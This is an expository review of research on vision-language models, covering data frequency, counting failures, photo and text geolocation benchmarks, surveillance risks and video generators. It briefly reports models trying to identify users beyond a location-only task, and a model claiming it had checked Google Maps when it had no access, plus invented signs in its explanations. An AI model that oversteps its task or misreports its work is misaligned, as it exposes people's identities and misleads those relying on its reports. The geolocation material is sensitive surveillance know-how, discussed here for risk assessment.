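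Copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's performance. Radford and colleagues found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 test collections, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. CLIP recognized only 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a very simple statistical model that works directly on the pixels, and its training data contained almost no pictures like them. The researchers concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of unfamiliar images and mostly avoids it by training on so much data that few images are unfamiliar.

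### What rare subjects cost

If that is right, a model's accuracy on a subject should depend on how often the subject appears in its training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) checked this using 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests. Most were objects, such as hats, and some were activities, such as brushing teeth. The researchers counted how often each concept appeared in five training collections, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million picture-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the caption contained the word and image-tagging software found the concept in the picture. Checking both matters because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and caption had none of the concepts in common.

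They then looked at the results of 34 models, of which 10 were CLIP models and 24 generated images from text. Performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency. For recognition, this means

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of matching pairs, and a and b depend on the model and the test. As an illustration with invented values, let a be 10 and b be 10 percentage points. Every tenfold increase in pairs then adds 10 points, and each gain costs ten times as many new pairs as the one before:

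| Pairs showing the concept | Accuracy | New pairs needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

Accuracy on rare subjects improves slowly as crawls grow. A subject that appears in one pair per million would have 400 pairs in a collection of CLIP's size and 100,000 in Wang and colleagues' 100-billion-pair collection. With the invented values above, this 250-fold increase would raise accuracy by only 24 points.

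Models might do better on common subjects because the training data contains more pictures that closely resemble the test images. To check, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained on a collection of 200 million pairs after the 50 million most similar to the tests were removed. Its accuracy was much lower, but the straight-line trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million machine-generated pairs with a different mix of subjects. However, the researchers did not vary the number of pictures of one subject while keeping everything else the same. Rare things may also be harder to recognize (a wormsnake looks a lot like other small snakes), which could explain part of the slope.

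More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in every collection, so merging several crawls won't fill the gaps. The researchers built a new test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and all 40 models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet went along with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

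Udandarao and colleagues support their findings by citing work from the same period by Parashar and colleagues, on a collection of 2 billion pairs. The findings are also consistent with the gain Wang and colleagues got from using new pictures instead of repeated ones. A model of this kind can probably recognize more subjects than any person can, but it may do worse than a specialist in a field that few people photograph. It is much better suited to working out where a photograph was taken.

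### Learning from pictures without captions

It is unclear how much of this ability depends on captions. Models trained on pictures alone used to do worse at answering questions about images than models trained with captions, but they had also trained on smaller and less varied collections. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* by training both kinds on the same 2 billion web images. Their caption-free models, called Web-DINO, receive altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and learn to give them similar numerical summaries. To test the models, they connected each one to the same language model, fine-tuned the language model on questions about pictures, and averaged the results of 16 tests.

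The caption-trained networks mostly stopped improving at around 3 billion weights, while Web-DINO kept improving and had the higher average from 5 billion weights upwards. The best version, which had 7 billion weights and had processed 8 billion images, averaged 55.2% at standard resolution. MetaCLIP, an established caption-trained network, reached 54.8%, and SigLIP 2, which had processed more than five times as many images as Web-DINO, reached 56.3%. The method evidently needs the variety of web pictures, because when Fan and colleagues trained the same kind of model on ImageNet alone, the scores were lower and did not rise with size.

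Web-DINO improved most on questions about charts and written text, which is surprising for a model that never saw a caption. Fan and colleagues suspected that it was learning from the signs, labels and diagrams inside the pictures. They used a small vision-language model to pick out such images and trained new networks on them, each with 2 billion weights:

| Training data | Charts and text | Average of all tests |
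|---|---|---|
| All images, with captions | 36.1% | 53.0% |
| All images, no captions | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| Images containing any text (50.3% of the total), no captions | 33.2% | 53.4% |
| Charts, tables and documents (1.3% of the total), no captions | 40.4% | 53.7% |

Each network processed 2 billion images, counting repeats, so the last one went through its 26 million pictures about 77 times. It still scored 4.3 points higher than the caption-trained network on charts and text, but about 2 points lower on general questions than the network trained without captions on the full set of pictures.

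These models are not entirely free of language, because they learned from pictures of writing and the attached language model supplied the words during the tests. Web-DINO can't name anything by itself, so unlike CLIP, it can't do zero-shot recognition. But the experiment shows that a network can learn from pictures alone how to tell things apart, and that another model can attach the names afterwards.

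### Whether vision and language models converge

Fan and colleagues suggest that features learned without captions work so well with a language model because image networks become more like language models internally as they process more pictures. This explanation applies the broader "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same internal representation of the world as they grow. If so, it would matter little whether a model learned from text or from images. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the evidence for the hypothesis is much weaker than later work assumed.

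The original evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, a vision model lists the k images most similar to it, and a language model does the same for the captions. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists:

s = |N(image) ∩ N(text)| / k

If each list has ten items and two of them match, s is 0.2. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with k = 10, a typical pair of models averaged 0.135, which is little more than one match in ten but well above the score of about 0.01 for random lists.

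A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only two cars, in which case both models will pair them because nothing else is closer. With millions of pictures, the vision model might match a car to another seen from the same angle, and the language model might match its caption to one about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the average score between vision and language models fell to 0.008. Any test of this kind gets stricter as the number of alternatives grows, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same conditions. When the lists of closest matches grew in proportion to the collection, to 1% of all items, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore form similar broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

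Huh and colleagues also reported that stronger language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues extended the comparison to 55 language models and found that agreement levels off among recent ones when strength is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when they used two tests closer to plain text prediction. They used a single family of vision models, so newer vision models might still agree more.

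The challenge is convincing about internal structure, but two models can arrange their knowledge differently and still give the same answers. The result therefore doesn't settle how much a model can learn about the visual world from text, though it removes one reason for assuming that text could replace pictures.

### Training on text, images and video together

Most vision-language models start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what the pictures contributed. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, instead trained models from scratch on a mixture of text, captioned images and video, using next-token prediction for text and noise removal for pictures. In most experiments, the pictures first passed through SigLIP 2, an encoder already trained on captioned web images, so only the main model was trained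 from scratch.

Adding video to the training data did almost no harm to language performance. A model trained on 520 billion text tokens and an equal number of video tokens predicted new web text slightly better than a model trained on the text alone. A model trained with captioned images instead of video did slightly worse than the text-only model. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, whose wording differs from ordinary prose. On a second, less familiar collection of text, all the mixed models did a little worse than the text-only one.

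Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) disagree. In the 268 training experiments in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, they found that text and images interfere with each other. Their visual data was captioned images, with no raw video, so the captions may again cause part of the interference. *More Than Seeing* (2026) supports this reading. It compares training on the same web sources with and without their visual content, using no pretrained image encoder, and finds that the visual content hardly affects learning from pure text.

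General data was also a good substitute for specialized data. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of general data. Every model trained on a mixture outperformed the first, whether the general data was text, captioned images or unlabeled video. The researchers then tested the model as a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. It had to predict a robot's next view from a few camera frames and a movement command. Replacing half of the robot data with ordinary video gave better route planning than using robot data alone. In another series, which used 200 billion tokens, performance was competitive with only 1% robot data, and larger shares added almost nothing. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can get most of an ability from general data and needs only a little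 specialized data to apply it.

Models need more data to learn from images than from text. For a standard model, the best number of training tokens grew with the computing budget C as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for images. With a hundred times more computing power, developers should therefore use about 11 times as much text and 18 times as much image data. Khandelwal and colleagues instead recommend increasing model size and data about equally for both, but they used a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. In Tong and colleagues' own mixture-of-experts models, the gap between text and images was half as large, but images still needed more data, so the design explains at most part of the disagreement.

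### Counting, tracing lines and judging space

CLIP was poor at counting objects, and its estimates of the distance to the nearest car could be close to random. Much stronger models still struggled with such tasks in 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 questions that require very little language or knowledge, based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all of them and averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, the best of the models available in January 2026, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%.

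| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Solving mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Counting identical patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% |
| Predicting the result of folding paper | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Four groups of 20 children, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a shorter version with 20 questions. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The age comparisons are rough because there were so few questions and the children all came from one school. The gap between the models and adults is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

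*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (October 2026) shows how uneven these abilities are. Its test, BedBench, uses computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each object shown from two opposite sides. The hardest task for the models was to count the blocks of each colour, with every count correct. Of 30 volunteers who answered one question each, 28 (93.3%) got it right, while the best of 16 models scored 7.2%. Yet the best models did better than the volunteers at judging whether an object fits into a container and whether it has a column above a certain height. The models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 but not the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

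Counting is difficult partly because it requires keeping track of what has been counted. A child counting dots will often point at each one. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested vision-language models with simple tools for marking what they had counted. With these tools, one mid-range model could count fifty dots exactly, where before it had guessed. Most of the others did no better or got worse, so a model must be able to use the marks reliably as well as place them.

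### Whether missing captions explain the failures

A natural explanation is that captions rarely mention such things. Someone who posts a picture of a birthday table writes "Ana turns six", not "eleven plates, four of them blue". In the matching task, a network that has found the cake and the candles can usually pick out the right caption without counting the plates, so training does little to teach it to count. Likewise, it can usually match a picture of a desk to its caption without tracing the path of a cable behind the desk.

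Several results fit this explanation. CLIP did worst on tasks that its training pairs were unlikely to cover. Tong and colleagues found that replacing web captions with machine-written descriptions improved later answers to questions about pictures, though they report this for a broad set of questions, not for counting in particular. The strongest support comes from BedBench, where fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on only 800 examples of the colour-counting task raised its accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%. A lack of suitable examples was clearly a large part of the problem.

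Captions without counts might leave the image encoder unable to register quantities, or they might leave the language part of the model without practice in reporting them. The BedBench results support the second explanation. The image encoder stayed unchanged during fine-tuning, so it must already have been supplying the necessary information. The researchers also trained a small separate model, called a probe, to read the counts from the visual data that reaches the language part of the original model. The probe recovered all the counts for 65.0% of the objects, compared with 3.0% for the model's own answers. Fan and colleagues' results with networks trained without captions also support the second explanation. If captions had made encoders miss visual detail, removing them should have helped a great deal on the tests that depend most on vision. At 2 billion weights the gain was only 1.4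 points, though it grew with model size.

Lack of practice doesn't explain everything. BedBench also asked the fine-tuned model which colours were most common in an object, which it should have been able to work out by counting. It answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures, but 74.2% when it received its own counts as text. When those counts were perfect, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. The model had learned to count when asked, but not to use that skill for other questions. Captions that mention numbers might therefore have to appear with many kinds of question before the skill becomes general.

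Chen and colleagues blame language itself. They think models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and reason about that, which loses the exact course of a curve or the shape of a gap. When following a line through a tangle, one model described the route as it went and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. If this is the cause, longer captions would help only up to a point, because some details are very hard to put into words. Koepke and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave language models increasingly detailed descriptions of the same photos. The language models' internal similarity to vision models rose at first but levelled off at around 100 to 250 words, well below the similarity between two vision models. This is only indirect support, because the study did not measure the ability to count.

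Image generators can partly test whether language is the bottleneck, since they can draw a solution instead of putting it into words. Chen and colleagues asked three of them to mark their solutions on the picture for 280 adapted questions. The best one, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three solved any mazes or line-connecting puzzles. The language bottleneck can't fully explain the failures if models that avoid it also fail, although video generators may be a fairer test because they can draw a path step by step.

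## Locating photographs: a case of better-than-expert performance

Geolocation means working out where a photo was taken using only what it shows. Some of the best human specialists play GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map. In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, explains how he located a photo of an ordinary road. A distant house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, as they often are in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia. Other players also look at soil, licence plates and the shape of roadside bollards. Each clue fits many places, so skilled players learn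 thousands of them and combine a few to locate a photo.

### How web photos could teach the skill

Suppose someone posts a holiday photo captioned "our hotel near Vigo", with eucalyptus trees and a flat signpost in the background. A model that learns to match pictures with captions can use both details to find the right caption, even though the person who posted the photo never thought about signposts. Training combines such clues from millions of captioned photos. GeoGuessr players also publish their tips in online guides.

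A model can find such clues without studying the guides. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) built a specialized geolocation system on top of CLIP. They trained it on Street View images with captions that gave the place, the climate and the side of the road on which people drive. When they mapped which parts of a picture influenced the system most, they found plants, road markings, utility poles and signs. Players' guides recommend the same features, but nobody had trained the system to look for them.

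### Anthropic's test on 6,000 photos

General-purpose models now do this without a specialized system. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a test on 6,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photos came from the public YFCC100M collection and had exact coordinates, which the researchers hid from the models. They removed pictures that are impossible to place, such as extreme close-ups, and sampled the rest by continent. The models had no access to metadata, search or other tools.

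Anthropic had no human results for these photos, so it used figures that Haas and colleagues had collected from GeoGuessr players in 458 matches. The table ranks both groups by median error, the distance within which half of the guesses fall.

| | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Players, Champion Division (top 0.01%) | 151 km | – |
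| Players, Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Players, Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, had the same median error as Sonnet 5 but placed far more photos within a kilometre. Models with the same median error can therefore differ widely in how often they locate a photo precisely.

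One photo showed a pub called the Stag's Head. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5 went back and forth at length before answering Melbourne. Mythos 5 used other clues in the picture and correctly answered Cape Town. The weaker models' mistake is what we would expect if accuracy depends on how often a subject appears in the training data.

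### Whether the comparison shows superhuman skill

Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The human figures are a weak basis for this because the players saw different pictures under different conditions, only some of which helped them.

Players had the large advantage of being able to turn around and move through the scene, while the models received one still image. When Haas and colleagues gave their system four views of each location instead of one, its median error fell from 131 km to 61 km. But the players were in live duels, where a player may have only 15 seconds left once the opponent has guessed, and the rounds get harder as a match goes on. Street View also shows plenty of empty roads, while people usually take photos of something worth remembering. On Flickr photos, though, GeoGuessr players would be unable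 to use some of their special knowledge, such as which camera Google used in which countries. It is hard to say which side these differences favour overall.

The age of the photos is another problem. Researchers have used images from the same Flickr collection for about ten years, so the models may have trained on some of the test photos along with their place names. They may also have seen other photos of the same spots. Haas and colleagues trained a second system on more than four million Flickr photos and compared their locations with those in four older tests. Depending on the test, 58% to 77% of the locations were within 100 metres of a training photo. A model can score well on such a test by remembering a particular square or bridge, which is useful but different from reasoning about signposts.

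Anthropic repeated its test on photos from after the models' training cutoff. It reports a similar spread of results but doesn't give the figures. The similar results make it unlikely that the models relied mainly on memorized photos, though their training data may still have covered the same places.

*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) independently tested a range of models on 52 photos that had never appeared online, some of them difficult. Postma and Ramalho are investigators at Bellingcat, a group that verifies images for journalism. The best models, including Claude Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, placed more than half the photos within 25 km. Their median error was therefore below 25 km, lower than any in Anthropic's test, although the photos and models differed. Several models placed at least ten photos within one kilometre, but none came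 close to finding the exact spot every time. The results are good evidence that the skill extends to new photos. The test compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they beat champions.

### Champions and models on the same scenes

Direct contests are better evidence. PIGEON, the specialized system, had the earliest clear win for a machine. It had a lower error than Champion Division players over the 458 matches, then beat one of the world's leading professionals in all six games they played. However, its developers had trained it on 100,000 locations from the game.

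Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, reached a different conclusion with general-purpose models. They used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr maps and three experts: Casapu and two Champion Division players. The experts named the right country for 97.3%, 96.7% and 90.0% of their scenes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2%, slightly above the lowest-scoring expert and about six points below the other two. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.4% and GPT-5 scored 88.4%.

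The conditions were still not quite equal. The experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have, and their percentages appear to cover only the 150 scenes that all three worked on. Naming the country is also a coarse measure, since a guess can be in the right country but 2,000 km from the right place. Talreja and colleagues judge that people are still slightly ahead and that the result probably depends on the set-up. They tested models from 2025, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures for the much newer Mythos models.

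A test from November 2026 comes closer to a real championship. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, let models turn, zoom and move through Street View scenes from 42 rounds of the 2023 and 2024 world finals. They scored each guess with the approximate GeoGuessr formula

score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492)

where d is the distance from the true location in kilometres. A guess that is 100 km off earns about 4,680 points, and one that is 1,000 km off earns about 2,560. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, which corresponds to an error of 70 km. Claude Opus 4.8 did best among 23 models with 4,352 points, or 207 km.

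Without the ability to move, Opus 4.8 rose to 4,646 points, equivalent to an error of about 110 km, after looking at less than a third of the full view in a typical round. With only 42 rounds, the remaining gap to the finalists could be partly chance. The conditions also differed. The players had one minute per round and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps and had to state coordinates without a map. Taking the better of two human guesses also sets a higher bar than a single champion would.

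The finals were broadcast publicly, so models might have learned the answers. To check, Mao and colleagues chose 80 other locations themselves. The models ranked almost identically on both sets, and 19 of the 23 scored higher on the new locations. If they had memorized the finals, they would have scored higher on those instead.

In these contests, the best general-purpose models performed at expert level, far above most people. Finding out whether the Mythos models are superhuman would require a match against the champions on the same photos. The finalists' 70 km suggests that the very best players do much better than the 151 km in Anthropic's comparison, though the two figures come from different rounds and were averaged differently.

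### What the faulty explanations suggest

Talreja and colleagues also asked the experts and the models to explain their answers. They scored each explanation from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched an expert's. Experts scored 57 against each other, because two people can use different clues for the same place. GPT-4.1 was the best model, with 44. As a baseline, a language model that was told the location but not shown the photo made up explanations that scored 18. Small open-weight models did only slightly better than this baseline, scoring between 22 and 29.

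The models tended to name a place first and then list reasons that fitted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a bollard as proof that a road in Czechia was in Germany, although the same feature occurs in several countries. For a photo from Ukraine, it gave the right country but claimed to have confirmed the exact location on Google Maps, which it could not use. Some models described signs that were not in the picture. Most also missed small details, such as the faint dashed lines at the edge of a road that a human expert used to identify the country as Norway.

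One plausible reading is that these models recognize a place from the overall impression, much as people recognize a friend's handwriting without being able to say how, and produce the reasons afterwards. That would fit their training, since matching pictures with captions rewards a model for linking a scene to a place name without requiring it to identify the decisive detail. This reading would also explain why good explanations and good guesses don't go together among the larger models. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations but named the right country only 77.8% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 90.4% with a lower explanation score.

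But the written reasons are poor evidence of what happens inside a model. A model may use a real clue and leave it out of its explanation. Talreja and colleagues also suspect that models lose small details when they compress the image. Either way, someone checking a location can't rely on the stated reasons, which may be false when the answer is correct and convincing when it is wrong.

### Which photos models can place

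Accuracy varies widely with the type of photo. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. GPT-4.1, the most accurate, placed 61% of photos resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location, but only 11.6% of street views from around the world within 100 km.

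About 85% of the social-media-like images contained writing, and a model can identify an address from a shop name if its training data mentioned the shop. The first figure therefore partly measures how well the models read text in images. Grainge and colleagues think the contrast arises mainly because the training data covered people-centred scenes better than ordinary roads.

Models can locate street images accurately when the images contain clear clues. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, found a median error of 4.2 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6,152 street scenes from 396 cities, after removing blurred pictures and those without signs or other clear clues. The same model's median error was 150 km on 2,929 photos that Google Maps users had taken at businesses and sights in the United States, many of them indoors. Across ten models, correct answers were more likely for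 city streets and landmarks than for rural, natural and indoor scenes. The models also did better in North America, Western Europe and Australia than in regions that people photograph less, as one would expect from training on scraped pictures.

A photo that looks easy to a person can mislead a model. For 澎湃新闻's *AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), Chinese fact-checkers rated the difficulty of ten photos from colleagues' phones, then gave them to six models and tools, some of which could search the web. They rated a picture taken beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles the easiest, but it came seventh in the models' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. Ten photos are too few to rank the models, but they are enough to show that human intuition about which pictures are safe to post is unreliable.

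### Pretraining or later training

Several results suggest that web data supplies much of the knowledge needed to locate photographs. The clearest evidence is still Wang and colleagues' pair of training runs, in which training on more varied web pictures made a model better at locating household photos.

In the simplest version of PIGEON that Haas and colleagues tried, they left CLIP unchanged and trained one added layer to convert its image summaries into regions of the world. With a single picture per location, this version named the right country 72% of the time and had a median error of 148 km. CLIP's summaries must already have contained a lot of geographic information. But the result doesn't come from pretraining alone, because the added layer learned from labelled locations which summaries belonged to which region.

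Grainge and colleagues tested one model with openly documented training data, IDEFICS, which learned from Wikipedia, web pages with pictures, and captioned web images. It named the right country for 70% of photos on average, close to several commercial models. But it usually failed to give usable coordinates and placed only 5% of the social-media-like photos within one kilometre of where they were taken. Web data of this kind may be enough for a model to recognize a country, but the result does little to explain where the newest models get their precision.

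Anthropic attributes the jump from Opus to Mythos to better vision and knowledge of the world, without separating the effects of pretraining and post-training. All the leading models in these tests had gone through post-training, and their developers do not disclose enough about their data to rule out training on geolocation specifically. Geolocation would suit reinforcement learning well, because the distance to the true location gives an automatic score. Mao and colleagues designed their environment for training as well as testing.

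Post-training can also hide what a model has learned. GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points on the 80 locations that Mao and colleagues selected, because it often declined to answer and received zero. When it did answer, it averaged 4,324. It may have answered the easier ones, but the gap is so wide that its overall score clearly understates how well it can locate photos. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same new photos would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, provided that both models guessed.

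### Locating people from what they write

Anthropic ran a companion test with text, using GeoText, a collection of Twitter posts from 2010 with the coordinates from which people sent them. The researchers defined a person's home as the centre of the small area from which most of their posts came, and kept 1,697 users for whom this worked. Each model received a week of posts with all account names replaced by codes and could use a restricted search tool.

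Mythos Preview had a median error of 20.1 km, Mythos 5 of 20.9 km, Opus 5 of 21.7 km and Sonnet 5 of 31.3 km. Kimi K3 had a median error of 26.4 km, although it searched for only 57% of the users. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 727 km. The differences between models were much smaller than for photos, so this ability is already widespread.

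A guess that is off by 20 km usually identifies the right metropolitan area but not the street. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one of six models guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Of these users, 95 had mentioned specific places, and 17 had revealed their location only through dialect and local references. The researchers attributed the close guesses for the other 23 mostly to luck.

Because the collection has long been public, Anthropic also tested whether the models had memorized it. It gave them only the codes of 185 users and asked where those users lived. No model could place them, and the median errors of 800 to 2,000 km were worse than always guessing New York. A separate monitor blocked any search that contained a user's code or copied a passage from a post. These checks make it unlikely that the models looked up the answers or remembered the dataset's labels. They do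 less to rule out that a model had seen the posts elsewhere under the original account names. The main test shows a useful ability, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show how the models compare with a trained analyst. Because the models could search, it is also weaker evidence than the photo test of what models learn from pretraining alone.

### Why cheaper analysis is a risk

Anthropic argues that the cost of surveillance has protected many people from it more than secrecy has. Plenty of revealing material is already public or for sale, but someone had to pay skilled analysts to go through it. A model that does part of this work lets small groups attempt surveillance they could not afford before, and lets governments examine data they had collected but lacked the staff to read.

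The available figures support the argument that a model doesn't have to be superhuman to change who can afford such work. Li and colleagues paid about half a cent per street photo for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or less than six dollars for a thousand. A human champion would need nearly 17 hours to locate a thousand photos at the one minute per round that finalists get. In another of Anthropic's tests, which used machine-written posts by fictional people, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical file of 37,000 words. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read it.

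Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists identification, tracking, threats against women and commercial misuse among the likely harms. Someone who posts often is more exposed than the results for single photos suggest, since one precise match may be enough to locate them. Anthropic reports that it has already found people misusing its models for surveillance. In its text test, the models regularly tried to identify users in order to locate them, although their task was only to find locations.

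Some developers have trained models to refuse to locate photographs. In the tests by Grainge and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable location for 61% of images, largely because it refused, while GPT-4.1 answered every time. Refusals offer little protection if another capable model will answer, and users can remove them from open-weight models by further training. Kimi K3 had a much larger median error than the Mythos models, but it placed one photo in six within a kilometre.

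Mistakes can also do harm. Postma and Ramalho point out that a wrong location in a military setting can lead to deaths, and they want people to verify every result. Checking uses up some of the labour the models save, and people who misuse the models have little reason to do it.

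## Video generators tested on visual tasks they were not trained for

The models that locate photographs learned from captions and place names as well as from pictures. Video generators also train with text descriptions, but they mostly predict footage. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why video prediction had mostly led to models that make videos, when next-token prediction on text had led to models that reason.

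Levine proposed that language models succeed by copying the results of human thinking. People observe the world, think about it and write down the results, so a model that copies their text can skip working out how to learn from raw experience, which a video model has to do. Levine called this copying an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Another explanation is that language models learn about the world much as people do, by applying a simple learning method to a lot of experience.

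The writer of a text has already picked out what people care about, but a video includes whatever the camera recorded. For example, a forum post about a squeaking bicycle may list the likely causes in the order to check them. A video of the same bicycle shows wheels, hands, floor tiles and shadows, without marking which of them matter. Levine gave a similar example in an interview, Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and people. A model can improve its predictions by learning about any of these, so it could spend a long time learning about clouds before it learned about the people.

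The contrast is less sharp on the real web, where tutorials, animated explanations and recordings of people solving puzzles also show the results of thinking. Still, if Levine is right, we would expect a video generator to be poor at tasks that require finding a solution. Three months after the essay, researchers at Google DeepMind published the main evidence against this.

### How to pose a maze as a video

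In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) ran zero-shot tests on Google's video generator Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. They generated 18,384 videos, measured performance on seven tasks and judged the results of another 62 by eye.

Veo accepts a starting image and a text prompt, so each task has to be presented as the start of a scene. For a maze, the starting image shows white corridors with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The prompt describes the red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on the green circle. Veo then generates eight seconds of video, and a program checks whether the red circle reached the goal without crossing a wall. For segmentation, or separating the objects in a picture, the prompt describes each object turning its own flat colour and the background fading away.

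| Task | Veo 3, best of ten tries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialized system |
| Segmentation | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image generator |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

The segmentation score is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct outline, divided by the total area the two cover. If a dog fills 100 pixels and the model colours 100 pixels, 85 of them on the dog, the score is 85/115, or 0.74. The pictures were easy, with one to three large objects, and a specialized system still did better. In edge detection, Veo 3 lost some points for outlining leaves and tyre treads that were missing from the answer key.

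The maze tests are most relevant to Levine's question because they require planning. The vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, but it fell behind on 9×9 mazes and generally struggled with mazes given as images. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. Video generators therefore seem to have some advantage on problems that are easier to draw than to describe.

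### What a best-of-ten score means

A score of 78% within ten tries (pass@10) is much less impressive than 78% on the first try. If all the mazes were equally hard and the tries were independent, a success rate of only 14% per try would produce it. If the model instead always solved 78% of the mazes and never solved the rest, its single-try rate would also be 78%. The actual single-try rate could be anywhere between these two figures. Under the first assumption, Veo 2's score of 14% would correspond to a success rate of only 1.5% per try. The improvement between the two versions, released about half a year apart, is large under either assumption.

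Extra tries help with mazes, because a simple program can pick out a correct path. They help less with segmentation, where the score of 0.74 comes from the best frame across all ten videos. At 24 frames per second, that is the best of 1,920 images, and the researchers could identify it only because they had the correct answer.

Wiedemer and colleagues were even more generous with the 62 tasks they judged by eye. They made twelve videos for each task and took a single success as a sign that the model has the ability. If an aimless animation happened to look right 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in twelve would be 46%, so one success is very weak evidence of ability.

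Other features of the study make the model look worse than it is. In one measured task, Veo 3 had to complete a pattern so that its two halves mirrored each other. The best and worst wordings of the prompt differed by 40 percentage points for recognizable shapes and by 64 for random patterns. Someone who tries only one wording may wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. Veo also tends to keep animating after finishing a task, which can spoil a correct answer before the last frame.

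Better prompts and more tries may not fix every failure. In the visual analogies, Veo 3 saw how one object changed and had to apply the same change to another. It could handle changes of colour and size, but did worse than random guessing on rotations and reflections. A model that scores below chance is making the same mistake repeatedly, and averaging its answers does not remove that mistake.

### Whether the video model found the solutions

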